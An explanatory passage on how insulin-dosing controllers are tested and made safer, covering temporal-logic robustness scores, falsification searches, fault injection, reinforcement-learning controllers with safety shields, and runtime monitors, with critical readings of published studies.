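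A simulated day either satisfies the formula or violates it, but a search also needs to know how close the day came to a violation. STL therefore has a robustness score. For a single comparison, the score is the margin, so a reading of 95 mg/dL scores 25. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the interval and "at some moment" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For readings of 95, 82 and 74, the score is

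$$\min(95-70,\; 82-70,\; 74-70) = \min(25, 12, 4) = 4.$$

A negative score is a violation. If the next reading were 66, the score would drop to −4. In *Signal Convolution Logic*, Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues (2018) describe the size of the score as the distance the whole signal can shift before the verdict changes. With a score of 4, every reading could be almost 4 mg/dL lower and the day would still pass.

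The same rules handle more complicated requirements. "Every low must end within 30 minutes" is

$$\Box\,\bigl(G < 70 \;\rightarrow\; \Diamond_{[0,\,30\,\text{min}]}\; G \ge 70\bigr).$$

"If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and "B". If glucose is 62 and climbs to 76 within the half hour, the score at that moment is max(−8, 6) = 6.

The score for "never below 70" measures how deep a low is but not how long it lasts. Five minutes at 66 mg/dL and five hours at 66 both score −4. Standard STL also has no operator that adds up time, so it is poorly suited to common treatment goals such as a limit on total hours above 180. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one. To score "at least three of five readings are 70 or higher", the method sorts the margins and takes the third largest. Readings of 95, 82, 74,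 66 and 60 then score 4, whereas "always" would score them −10. In one of the paper's simulated days, glucose rose above 180 three times, for 170, 130 and 80 minutes. Each episode was fairly short, but the total of 380 minutes exceeded a limit of 25 per cent of the day (360 minutes).

### How the search lowers the score

A falsification tool repeatedly runs a simulation, calculates the score and changes the inputs, looking for lower scores. Suppose the reference adult eats 60 g of carbohydrate and would settle at 130 mg/dL with the right dose. The tool may change the grams entered and the sensor error before the meal. Each extra 10 g entered adds one unit of insulin, and a reading 20 mg/dL too high adds 0.4 units to the correction.

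| Carbohydrate entered | Sensor error | Glucose settles at | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g | none | 130 | 60 |
| 60 g | 20 too high | 110 | 40 |
| 70 g | none | 80 | 10 |
| 70 g | 20 too high | 60 | −10 |

Neither error causes hypoglycemia alone, but the two together do. If the tool recorded only "pass" or "fail", the first three runs would give no guidance on what to try next. The score shows that each error pushes glucose towards the limit, which is a reason to test them together.

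In a real controller, the score doesn't fall so smoothly, because a small change in one input can switch the pump from one mode to another. A tool that only accepts lower scores may get stuck at a low score that isn't a failure. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting an input with a higher score. The cross-entropy method samples many inputs, keeps the lowest-scoring ones and concentrates the next samples around them. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) combines simulated annealing with a calculation of which small change lowers the score. That calculation needs the system's equations, so the method loses one of falsification's main advantages.

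### Two early searches on insulin controllers

The two best-documented searches for failures in insulin controllers date from the mid-2010s and tested designs older than today's commercial systems. In 2015, Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues tested a PID controller that manages insulin overnight and leaves mealtime doses to the user (*Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*). They rebuilt the controller from published descriptions and ran it with an earlier version of the UVA/Padova simulator's body model.

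The tool, S-Taliro, could vary nearly 130 inputs. Dinner could contain 50 to 150 g of carbohydrate, and a later snack up to 40 g. The user could take the meal dose up to 15 minutes early or late, and each sensor reading could be off by up to 20 mg/dL in either direction. S-Taliro found violations of three of six requirements.

| Requirement | Broken? | Most extreme case reported |
|---|---|---|
| Never below 70 mg/dL | no | about 75 |
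| Never above 350 | yes | 472 |
| No insulin from the controller at 90 or below | yes | not given |
| At most 200 at wake-up time | no | 180 |
| Never 240 or above for three hours in a row | yes | not given |
| Never 70 or below for two and a half hours in a row | no | 85 or below throughout |

S-Taliro found the glucose reading of 472 in under five seconds, but almost an hour of searching produced no hypoglycemia. The permitted range for meal insulin was only 0 to 0.01 units per gram, so a 150 g dinner would get at most 1.5 units, when the reference adult needs 15. Unless that range is a misprint, the search covered severe underdoses but no meal overdoses. Highs were then much easier to find than lows, and the lack of hypoglycemia offers little reassurance.

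In *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues tested the actual software of an overnight controller, about 900 lines of code. Patients had already used an earlier prototype in clinical trials. The controller uses a Kalman filter to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead. It stops the pump if the predicted level is 80 mg/dL or lower, unless the pump has already been off for too long, and can add insulin if the predicted level is 150 mg/dL or higher.

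The search had 127 inputs, 120 of which were sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL. This time, meal insulin ranged from half to twice what the reference adult needs. S-Taliro found violations of eight of the ten requirements. In one run, errors in the readings raised the predicted glucose, and the controller resumed background insulin while true glucose was below 70. In another, the pump stopped for five minutes when glucose was around 400.

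The most worrying violations came from simulating the same evening twice, once with the controller and once without it. S-Taliro found evenings in which the controller caused hypoglycemia even though glucose would have stayed above 80 without it. A clinical trial can't make this comparison because a person can't repeat the same evening.

These results give little indication of how often such failures would happen. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues identify sensor error as the most important cause, but their tool could set each error freely within a permitted range. If one reading is 20 mg/dL too low and the next is 20 too high, the readings rise by 8 mg/dL a minute, about three times as fast as after the reference adult's unannounced 60 g meal. Real errors usually change more gradually. On the other hand, the permitted range excluded a constant offset of 30 mg/dL. The body model also left out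 exercise and the hormones that help the body recover from low blood glucose.

The score contributed less than the method's name suggests. Simulated annealing did worse than random sampling, possibly because there were so many inputs. The tool therefore found all eight kinds of violation by trying inputs at random, and used the score mainly to pick out the most extreme runs.

### Later tools

Some later work on insulin returned to proofs, using simpler controllers. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) studies a controller that only switches between preset insulin rates.

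An annual competition, ARCH-COMP, tests falsification tools on shared problems. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared a new tool with the 2024 entrants, and all of them found violations at nearly the same rate. They differed in how many simulations they needed, which matters because each run can be slow. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' longest searches ran about 100 simulations an hour or fewer.

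*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to search for violations and tests it on the 2025 competition problems. To save money, the researchers allowed it 100 simulations per search instead of the usual 1,500, so the results may understate its success rate. They also left out the competition's pacemaker problem because its code was not in the public collection they used. Faster search tools do not make the simulated body more realistic.

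### Fault injection

The searches so far assume that the device works as designed. Fault injection tests what happens when part of it breaks. Engineers insert a fault, such as a frozen sensor reading, into the simulated device and watch how the rest of the system responds.

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a public test environment for this. They based its faults on recalls reported to the FDA:

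| Fault | What the software does | Example from a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate | sets a value to zero | a pump stops delivering if the user doesn't act on an error message |
| Hold | keeps repeating an old value | a receiver gets stuck on its start-up screen |
| Add or subtract | shifts a value up or down | a cancer drug makes the sensor read too high |

Another recall in the "add or subtract" group concerned a pump controller that slowed down after about two months of use and then failed to subtract the correct amount of insulin on board from suggested doses. The same kind of mistake put the reference adult 75 mg/dL below target in the earlier example.

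Zhou and colleagues combined 14 fault scenarios with nine combinations of start time and duration and seven starting glucose levels, for a total of 882 runs of 12.5 hours for each virtual patient. In one run, a sensor fault made the controller increase insulin sharply although glucose was not high, and glucose fell below 50 mg/dL. Faults led to dangerously high or low glucose in 33.9 per cent of runs with one simulator and 39.3 per cent with the other.

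The researchers put a fault in every run, so those percentages are not the risk of using an insulin pump. To estimate that risk, one would multiply the chance of harm after each fault by how often the fault occurs in daily use, but recall records do not give that frequency. The tests are more useful for comparing designs. If a new safety rule reduces the harm in the same 882 runs, it probably helps against those faults.

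### Why the simulated controllers beat the clinical trial

Zhou and colleagues also compared two simulated controllers with a six-month clinical trial in 168 people. They tested OpenAPS, open-source software that people with diabetes run on their own pumps, on a simulator called Glucosym. On the UVA/Padova simulator, they tested a basal-bolus controller, which gives a fixed background rate of insulin plus calculated meal doses.

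| Share of time | Clinical trial | OpenAPS, simulated | Basal-bolus, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | 66.18% | 93.49% | 79.46% |
| Above 180 | 32.07% | 3.95% | 20.16% |
| Below 70 | 1.75% | 2.56% | 0.05% |
| Below 54 | 0.33% | 0.12% | 0.02% |

The result for OpenAPS can't show how good its algorithm is, although Zhou and colleagues take it as evidence of that. The simulations used only five of the trial's participants, with body parameters estimated from ten days of each person's data. Over six months, the real participants ate, exercised and fell ill, but Zhou and colleagues leave proper models of meals and activity to future work.

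Zhou and colleagues also do not state which groups of trial participants the 66.18 per cent covers. Two thirds of the participants used a closed loop, and the others used a pump that did not adjust itself. The trial patient in one of the paper's examples has a fixed background rate, so the comparison may include people who had no closed loop.

The basal-bolus result is the best reason to be suspicious of the simulation. This controller makes no adjustments between meals, yet it kept simulated patients' glucose in range for longer than that of the trial participants, most of whom had a modern closed loop. The most likely explanation is that glucose is easier to control in the simulation, where, for example, the dose formula receives the exact carbohydrate content of each meal.

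Even the two simulated controllers are hard to compare, because each ran on a different simulator. The 14-percentage-point gap could come from the controllers, the virtual patients or both. The virtual patients on OpenAPS also spent more time below 70 mg/dL than the trial participants, about 37 minutes a day against 25, although their average looked far better. A fair test would run both controllers on the same virtual patients with the same meals, and a comparison with real treatment needs a randomized clinical trial.

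### How a simulator came to replace animal tests

Before developers test a new controller in people, they need evidence that it is reasonably safe. This evidence used to come from animal tests, such as a 2007 study, cited by Cameron and colleagues, in which researchers tried a controller on diabetic pigs. Animal tests are slow and expensive, and a few pigs can't represent the range of insulin needs among children and adults. Virtual patients based on human measurements can cover more of that range, and a computer can test a controller on all of them quickly.

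The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator in 2008, which was the first acceptance of its kind according to Zhou and colleagues, and later accepted the updated version. This acceptance covers only the step before human trials. To replace an animal test, a simulator must be at least as informative about people as a test on pigs, which is a much lower standard than predicting what will happen to a particular user.

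Developers also tend to run simulations that miss rare failures. Cameron and colleagues describe the typical test as repeating a fixed meal schedule for many virtual patients and reporting results such as average time in the target glucose range. A controller can do well on that test and still fail when a patient eats a late snack while the sensor is faulty.

Zhou and colleagues checked virtual patients against real ones by giving the simulators the insulin doses from the trial records and comparing the resulting glucose with the sensor readings. In one example, the two curves agreed well for six hours and then separated, which they attribute to food and activity missing from the simulator's inputs. With the estimated parameters, the UVA/Padova simulator kept glucose mostly between 100 and 300 mg/dL and produced too few extreme values. This is a serious flaw for a safety test, because its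 purpose is to find severe lows. Glucosym matched the overall distribution better.

Simulation results also depend on the virtual patients. Glucosym's are based on ten real adults with an average age of 42.5 (*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, 2021), so engineers can learn little from them about a six-year-old. Simulated users also don't panic, fall asleep on the sensor or take a second dose because the first seems slow, unless someone includes that behaviour in the model.

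### Empty searches and unrealistic failures

A search that finds no failures does not prove that a controller is safe. Yaghoubi and Fainekos point out that falsification assumes a design error exists, so a search that finds none may just have tested the wrong input values. With 127 inputs, testing only the lowest and highest value of each would take 2¹²⁷ simulations, or about 10³⁸.

Random sampling does allow a limited statistical statement. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran 750 simulations without finding one in which the controller added extra insulin at a glucose of 80 mg/dL or below. If a share *p* of all possible evenings in their ranges broke the requirement, the chance of missing every one would be

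$$(1-p)^{750},$$

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 0.4 per cent. One can therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 250 of these random evenings would break it. If real evenings were like the simulated ones, a rate of one in 250 would still mean 6,000 violations a night among 1.5 million users. A guided search doesn't permit even this calculation, because each new input depends on the earlier results.

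When a search finds a failure, engineers have to decide whether it could happen to a real person. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wanted to estimate the likelihood of each violation before changing the software, but they had no data for this. A simple first check is to replay the failure with smaller or smoother sensor errors. If the failure disappears once the errors resemble those of a real sensor, it is probably a product of the simulation. If it persists, the controller's rules are worth examining more closely.

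Fixing every violation without this check could make a device worse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest keeping the controller from resuming insulin during a low by requiring glucose to rise above a set level first. That would help in a real low, but when someone is lying on the sensor and it reads falsely low, the rule would keep the pump off for longer and let glucose rise.

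## Controllers that learn from data

Most of the controllers described so far calculate doses from formulas that engineers wrote. A learned controller derives its dosing rule from experience, usually through reinforcement learning. The software tries doses on a simulated patient, receives a reward for good glucose levels, and shifts towards doses that bring higher rewards. The finished rule, called a policy, gives each available dose a probability based on the latest readings. Engineers don't have to write equations for the body, but they can't determine the dosing rule by inspecting the trained network.

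### Learning under a cost limit

If the reward is the only goal, a controller may accept an occasional severe low in exchange for better glucose the rest of the time. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore gives unsafe states a separate cost and limits its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

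Here π is the policy, *R* the reward, *C* the cost and *d* the limit. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later events less weight, and *P* describes how the patient's body responds to each action. Many algorithms enforce the limit by maximising the reward minus a multiple of the cost, and they increase the multiplier for as long as the cost exceeds *d*.

The limit applies to an average, so it permits rare disasters. If *d* is 1 per day and a severe low counts as 50, a policy can cause one every 50 days and stay within the limit.

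The average also depends on *P*. Suppose a policy learns on the reference adult, whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin. At a reading of 210 mg/dL it gives 2 units, glucose settles at 110, and the cost is zero. In a patient whose glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit, the same dose lowers glucose to 50. Both patients had the same reading, and the training data included nothing from the second. A policy can therefore meet its limit in training and break it with every correction dose in someone else. Engineers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift.

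### Eight algorithms on unfamiliar patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this shift reduces safety. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, has nine groups of ten virtual patients, one for each combination of age (children, adolescents or adults) and diabetes type (type 1, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one).

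In each group, eight constrained algorithms trained only on patient 1. Training lasted five million five-minute steps, or more than 47 years of simulated life. Kwon and colleagues then ran the policies on patients 2 to 10 for seven days without further training. Their summary measure, the risk index, averages a score that is zero at a glucose level near 112 mg/dL, about 8 at both 70 and 180, and about 18 at 54.

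| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change in points | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
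| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The researchers' goals were more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven algorithms met both goals on the training patient, but all seven missed both on the new patients. A drop of ten percentage points in time in range adds about two and a half hours outside the range every day. PCPO controlled glucose badly on the training patient and the new patients alike, so its small gain on the new patients is not evidence that its learning transfers.

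The task was in some ways easier than running a real insulin device. The policy received the time and size of the next scheduled meal and the amount of carbohydrate still in the stomach, which no sensor can measure. It could recommend food as well as insulin, and the simulated patients followed its advice. The simulator blocked any insulin dose when blood glucose was below 70 mg/dL.

Training on a single patient is an extreme choice, however. Policies trained on many patients might lose less performance on new ones, which the benchmark does not test. Patient 1 may also be easier to control than the other nine, in which case part of the drop is not a failure to transfer. Training a separate controller on each of the other nine would have distinguished between the two explanations.

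### A shield that forecasts each dose

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a runtime filter that checks the learned policy's actions before they take effect and blocks or penalizes any predicted to be unsafe. The shield does not change the policy.

The check relies on a second neural network, which forecasts glucose for two hours. From simulated data, this network learns a set of basic patterns of glucose change. For each patient it then looks for the mixture of patterns that best fits recent data:

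$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \lVert \Phi w - y \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The columns of Φ are the patterns, *y* contains the patient's actual glucose changes, and *w* contains the weight of each pattern. The last term keeps the weights small so that a few odd readings do not distort the mixture. This calculation adapts the forecast to a new patient without retraining the network.

The shield takes the policy's most probable insulin doses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. What it does next depends on current glucose:

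| Current glucose | Action of the shield |
|---|---|
| Below 60 mg/dL | rescue rule: favors a carbohydrate snack, for example 15 g, and penalizes all insulin |
| 60 to 80 | no forecast check |
| 80 or higher | penalizes doses whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above a limit set somewhat under 180 |

The researchers turned the check off between 60 and 80 because small amounts of noise there made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. Another fixed rule, which needs no forecast, discourages all but the two lowest insulin settings when glucose is between 70 and 180.

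### The safety theorem

The lower threshold of 80 is 10 mg/dL above the limit for hypoglycemia, to leave room for forecast errors. Kwon and colleagues turn this margin into a theorem. Let *G_τ*(*a*) be true glucose at time τ after action *a*, and *Ĝ_τ*(*a*) the forecast. Call the forecaster reliable if, for any action,

$$P\Big(\max_{\tau}\big[\hat G_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\big] \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

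where τ runs over the forecast period. In other words, the forecast is rarely more than ε too high. If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, then after any permitted action, glucose stays at or above 70 for the whole period with probability at least 1 − α.

The forecast for a permitted action is at least 70 + ε, and with probability at least 1 − α, true glucose is never more than ε below the forecast. True glucose therefore stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α.

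### Testing the theorem's conditions

The proof is correct, but its guarantee depends entirely on the forecaster being reliable. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL on simulated days held out of training. The average error on unseen patients was much larger, at 30 for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults, presumably also in mg/dL. In five of the nine groups the average error exceeded the margin, so the forecaster is probably not reliable in the theorem's sense for any useful α. Adapting the mixture to each patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10 per cent compared with average weights.

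Even a low average error rate would not be enough, because the shield selects doses by their forecasts. Suppose it checks 1,000 doses and the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high for 50 of them, or 5 per cent. An overestimate makes a dose look safer, so these doses pass more often. If the shield permits 200 doses, including 40 of the overestimated ones, the error rate among permitted doses is 20 per cent. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring reliability for every action in every situation, which an average over test data cannot establish.

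The guarantee also ends after two hours, but insulin keeps working for longer. Under the straight-line rule with a four-hour duration, 1.5 units of a 3-unit dose have yet to act after two hours. If glucose is then 100 mg/dL and no food is arriving, it will fall by another 75 mg/dL. In the simulation, the controller could recommend a snack at that point and the patient would eat it, but a pump user may be asleep and unable to respond.

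The theorem also assumes that the shield forbids unsafe actions, but the shield only makes them less likely. It multiplies the probability of each flagged action by *e*⁻⁵, *e*⁻¹⁰ or *e*⁻¹⁵, depending on the algorithm, and then rescales all probabilities to add up to one. With the weakest penalty, if the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, the unsafe dose keeps a probability of about 6 per cent. If the policy gives the unsafe dose 99.9 per cent, it keeps 87 per cent. Even the rescue rule below 60 mg/dL works through such penalties.

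The same formula gives no forecast penalty to doses outside the screened set, which the theorem does not cover. When glucose is already above the upper limit, every screened dose breaks that limit and receives the same penalty. If the screened doses start with a combined probability of 99 per cent, a penalty of *e*⁻¹⁰ raises the combined probability of the unscreened doses from 1 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

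No forecast check applies when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where a wrong dose does the most harm, so there is no guarantee in that range. The benchmark provides little information about glucose between 60 and 70, because the simulator itself blocks insulin delivery below 70.

Meals are the remaining weak point. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. An unannounced meal makes the forecast too low, so the shield may hold back insulin the patient needs. Skipping a scheduled meal is more dangerous, because the forecast includes that meal and the shield could approve a full dose for food the patient doesn't eat.

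### Fewer lows, more highs

The shield still improved most simulated results. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues built a shield from fixed rules. Below 70 mg/dL it forces a snack and blocks insulin. Below 100 and falling, it blocks mealtime and correction doses. Above 250, it forces a correction dose if less than 2 units are on board. These are the results for two of the better algorithms on unfamiliar patients with type 1 diabetes:

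| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, forecasts | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag, forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

The event percentages and time in range do not add up to 100, so the event percentages are not shares of time. The fixed rules reduced lows and increased highs with all eight algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, the resulting low triggers a snack, and the snack raises glucose again. They conclude that fixed rules replace one danger with another.

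That conclusion holds for these rules, but we can infer little from it about the low-glucose suspension in commercial pumps, which the researchers wanted to imitate. When a commercial pump suspends delivery, it stops background insulin and does not require the user to eat. In the simulation, background insulin continued throughout.

The fixed rules also produced fewer lows than the forecasting shield with every algorithm. Someone who fears severe lows above all might reasonably prefer the fixed rules, although their risk index was worse. With four of the eight algorithms, the forecasting shield made highs slightly more frequent, which contradicts the paper's claim that it reduced both highs and lows with every algorithm. The shield's gains can't all come from forecasting, because it includes two rules that don't use a forecast.

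The gains were largest in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by about 14 points for CPO and PPO-Lag. In type 2 without a pump, glucose became more variable with three algorithms. The shield could do little where the policy itself was poor, as with PCPO, because it only chooses among the actions the policy proposes.

In a further test, patients followed only half of the recommendations, and shielded controllers still had 2 to 5 percentage points more time in range than unshielded ones. However, the researchers tried four penalty sizes for each algorithm and reported the one with the best time in range, which favors the shield.

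### Weighing each dose by its risk

The benchmark's shield corrects a policy after training, whereas Liu and colleagues build a risk estimate into the controller's choice of dose. Their controller uses current glucose, the glucose trend, the previous dose and an estimate of insulin on board, without a belief state.

One network estimates the risk ρ of each possible dose, from 0 to 1. Five others, called critics, each estimate the long-term reward of that dose. If *Q*⁺ is the highest of the five estimates and *Q*⁻ the lowest, the value of dose *a* is

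$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = (1-\rho(a))\,Q^{+}(a) + \rho(a)\,Q^{-}(a).$$

Suppose the critics' estimates for one dose range from 2 to 10, and its risk is 0.2. Its value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. A smaller dose with estimates between 8 and 8.5 and a risk of 0.05 has a value of 8.475, so the controller chooses the smaller dose, although its highest estimate is lower.

Before comparing values, the controller discards every dose with a risk above 0.25. If none is left, it falls back on the dose with the lowest risk, without using the critics. So when the formula does choose the dose, it never gives the cautious estimate *Q*⁻ more than a quarter of the weight. In one analysis, predicted risk was above 0.25 in 47.6 per cent of steps. If that figure refers to the doses the controller gave, the fallback rule chose almost half of them.

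Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.998 between predicted risk and the risk they calculated afterwards using the next glucose response. The controller acts every three minutes, and a dose has almost no effect in that time, so the next reading is nearly the same after a small dose as after a large one. A network can predict that reading well without having learned much about the danger of the dose. The researchers note that they compared the prediction with the controller's own risk target, not with an independent clinical measure.

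The main test used ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents. The controller trained on each patient for 30 simulated days and then ran on the same patient for 14 more.

| Controller | Adults: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Adolescents: in range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
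| PPO (no safety limit) | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
| Belief-based | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |

The risk-gated controller had the most time in range for both adults and adolescents, but in each group another method was better at avoiding lows. Adults spent about an hour a day below 70 mg/dL with it, compared with 27 minutes with Safe-PPO, a learned controller with a safety constraint. Adolescents spent 2 hours and 40 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL with the risk-gated controller. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by their average place for time in range, lows and highs, which gives lows no more weight than highs.

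The risk-gated controller leads PID by only 1.6 points among adults, and the standard deviation between patients was 12 points for the risk-gated controller and 19 for PID. With ten patients, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The risk-gated controller has a clearer advantage in preventing lows, which it reduced by more than half among adults compared with PID.

The learned gate achieved these results with help from fixed rules, which stopped insulin when glucose was low or falling dangerously, and from a simple rule-based controller, which chose the doses at the start of training. Patients ate four meals a day at roughly fixed times. Every controller had already learned on the patient it treated, so the test does not show how the controllers would handle the distribution shift that lowered seven algorithms' results by 8 to 13 points in the ICML benchmark.

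In a simulated robot navigation task, the same gating rule reduced safety costs by two thirds compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it earned less than half the reward.

### From simulation to patients

A controller can spend a month learning by trial and error on a virtual patient, but doing so on a real patient could cause harm. Medical researchers therefore often use offline reinforcement learning, in which the software learns from records of past treatment. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) presents a dataset for this purpose, drawn from 12,209 intensive-care patients who received insulin into a vein. The dataset contains 376,310 decisions, one for each blood glucose measurement at which a clinician could have changed the dose.

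Earlier datasets of this kind often grouped events into fixed blocks, for example of four hours, although clinicians measure and act at irregular times. Frost and Harris show that assumptions about timing can change the dosing policy an algorithm learns from the same records. They trained two algorithms, each in two versions. One version reduces the weight of future results by 5 per cent per decision, however much time has passed. The other reduces it by 0.1 per cent per minute, or 6 per cent after one hour and 21 per cent after four.

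Testing a policy on old records is also difficult, because the records don't show what would have happened after a dose that nobody gave. Researchers use another model to estimate the results the new policy would have achieved. By this estimate, the learned policies did better than the clinicians in the records. However, Frost and Harris warn that such evaluations can make a policy look beneficial when it would harm patients.

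Clinical trials could settle the matter, but Frost and Harris describe prospective trials of reinforcement learning in medicine as scarce, for ethical and practical reasons. The policies in their study and in the two simulation studies have not dosed real patients. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any learned dosing controller is in routine use or in a trial. Manufacturers keep their algorithms secret, so a commercial device could contain learned components without outsiders knowing. A controller that kept learning after approval would also come to differ from the version the regulator had examined.

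## Monitors, alarms and fallback modes

Some failures get past the proofs, simulations and training that engineers carry out before a device treats anyone, so insulin devices also have protections that act during use. The simplest are fixed limits on the dose. More elaborate ones include runtime monitors, software that watches the system and warns or intervenes when it predicts danger. Most of these protections use the same glucose sensor as the controller, so a faulty sensor can give both wrong readings at once.

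### Dose limits, suspension and preset delivery

The pump can enforce a dose limit from its own records, so the limit still works when the sensor is wrong. But no single limit suits both true and false readings. If the reference adult's glucose is 110 mg/dL, the software can add at most 0.8 units before glucose drops below 70. A true reading of 250 requires 2.8 units. If the designer allows 2.8 units, a false reading of 250 can cause a life-threatening low, but if the limit is 0.8 units, the dose would lower a true 250 only to 210.

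Low-glucose suspension stops background insulin when the glucose reading falls below a threshold or, in predictive versions, when the device forecasts a low. Tandem's Mobi pump, for example, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts insulin accordingly, according to the Tandem Diabetes Care press release *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*.

The forecast matters because insulin acts slowly. Suppose glucose is at 140 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. A device that extends this trend for 30 minutes predicts 80 and, if that is its limit, stops the pump immediately. The suspension takes effect about 20 minutes later, when glucose is near 100. A device that waits for a reading of 70 stops the pump 35 minutes after the first device does. If the fall continued, glucose would be near 30 by the time that suspension took effect.

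If the sensor reads too low, suspension can withhold insulin that the person needs, and if it reads too high, the pump can keep delivering insulin when glucose really is low. Some designers limit how long a suspension can last, as in the overnight controller that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested. The limit resumes insulin delivery when a sensor is stuck at a low value, but it also does so when glucose really is low for longer than the limit.

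When sensor readings stop arriving, a hybrid system usually returns to the background rates that the user or clinician programmed. Sensor errors can't affect these rates, but the device switches to them only when data are missing. A sensor that reads 30 mg/dL too low all night keeps sending data, so the closed loop keeps running. The programmed rates may also be out of date. If a child's insulin needs have doubled since the clinic last set the rates, the fallback delivers half of what the child needs.

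Gaps in the data can also cause errors in the closed loop itself. In February 2025, Tandem acted on a defect in version 7.9 of the software for two of its pumps, according to an FDA recall record. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of a gap, the software calculated the trend across the gap incorrectly and could deliver too much or too little insulin. According to a companion FDA record, which lists 85 units, users had to turn off the Control-IQ+ algorithm immediately but could continue with the preset delivery in their programmed profile.

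### Monitors that judge each dose in context

Cutting insulin is sensible at some glucose levels and dangerous at others. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* presents a monitor that takes such differences into account and checks each command before the pump carries it out. Its inputs are glucose, insulin on board, how fast each is changing, and whether the command would increase, decrease, stop or maintain delivery. Twelve rules in signal temporal logic define which commands are unsafe in which situations. The first is

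$$\Box\,\bigl(G > G_{target} \,\wedge\, \tfrac{dG}{dt} > 0 \,\wedge\, \tfrac{dIOB}{dt} < 0 \,\wedge\, IOB < \beta_1 \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{decrease}\bigr)$$

Under this rule, the controller must not decrease insulin if glucose is above target and rising while insulin on board (*IOB*) is falling and already below β₁. For example, if β₁ is 1 unit for the reference adult and glucose is 200 mg/dL and rising, cutting insulin breaks the rule when IOB is falling and at 0.6 units, but not when it is at 3 units. The monitor replaces any command that breaks a rule. If the danger is an overdose, it stops insulin delivery. In the tests, it delivered insulin at a fixed maximum rate if the danger was too little insulin.

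The researchers used the fault-injection runs described earlier to learn the thresholds for each patient and to test the monitor. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect monitor and falls with every missed hazard or false alarm:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

A monitor that catches 97 of 100 hazards and raises three false alarms scores 0.97.

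| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA/Padova |
|---|---|---|
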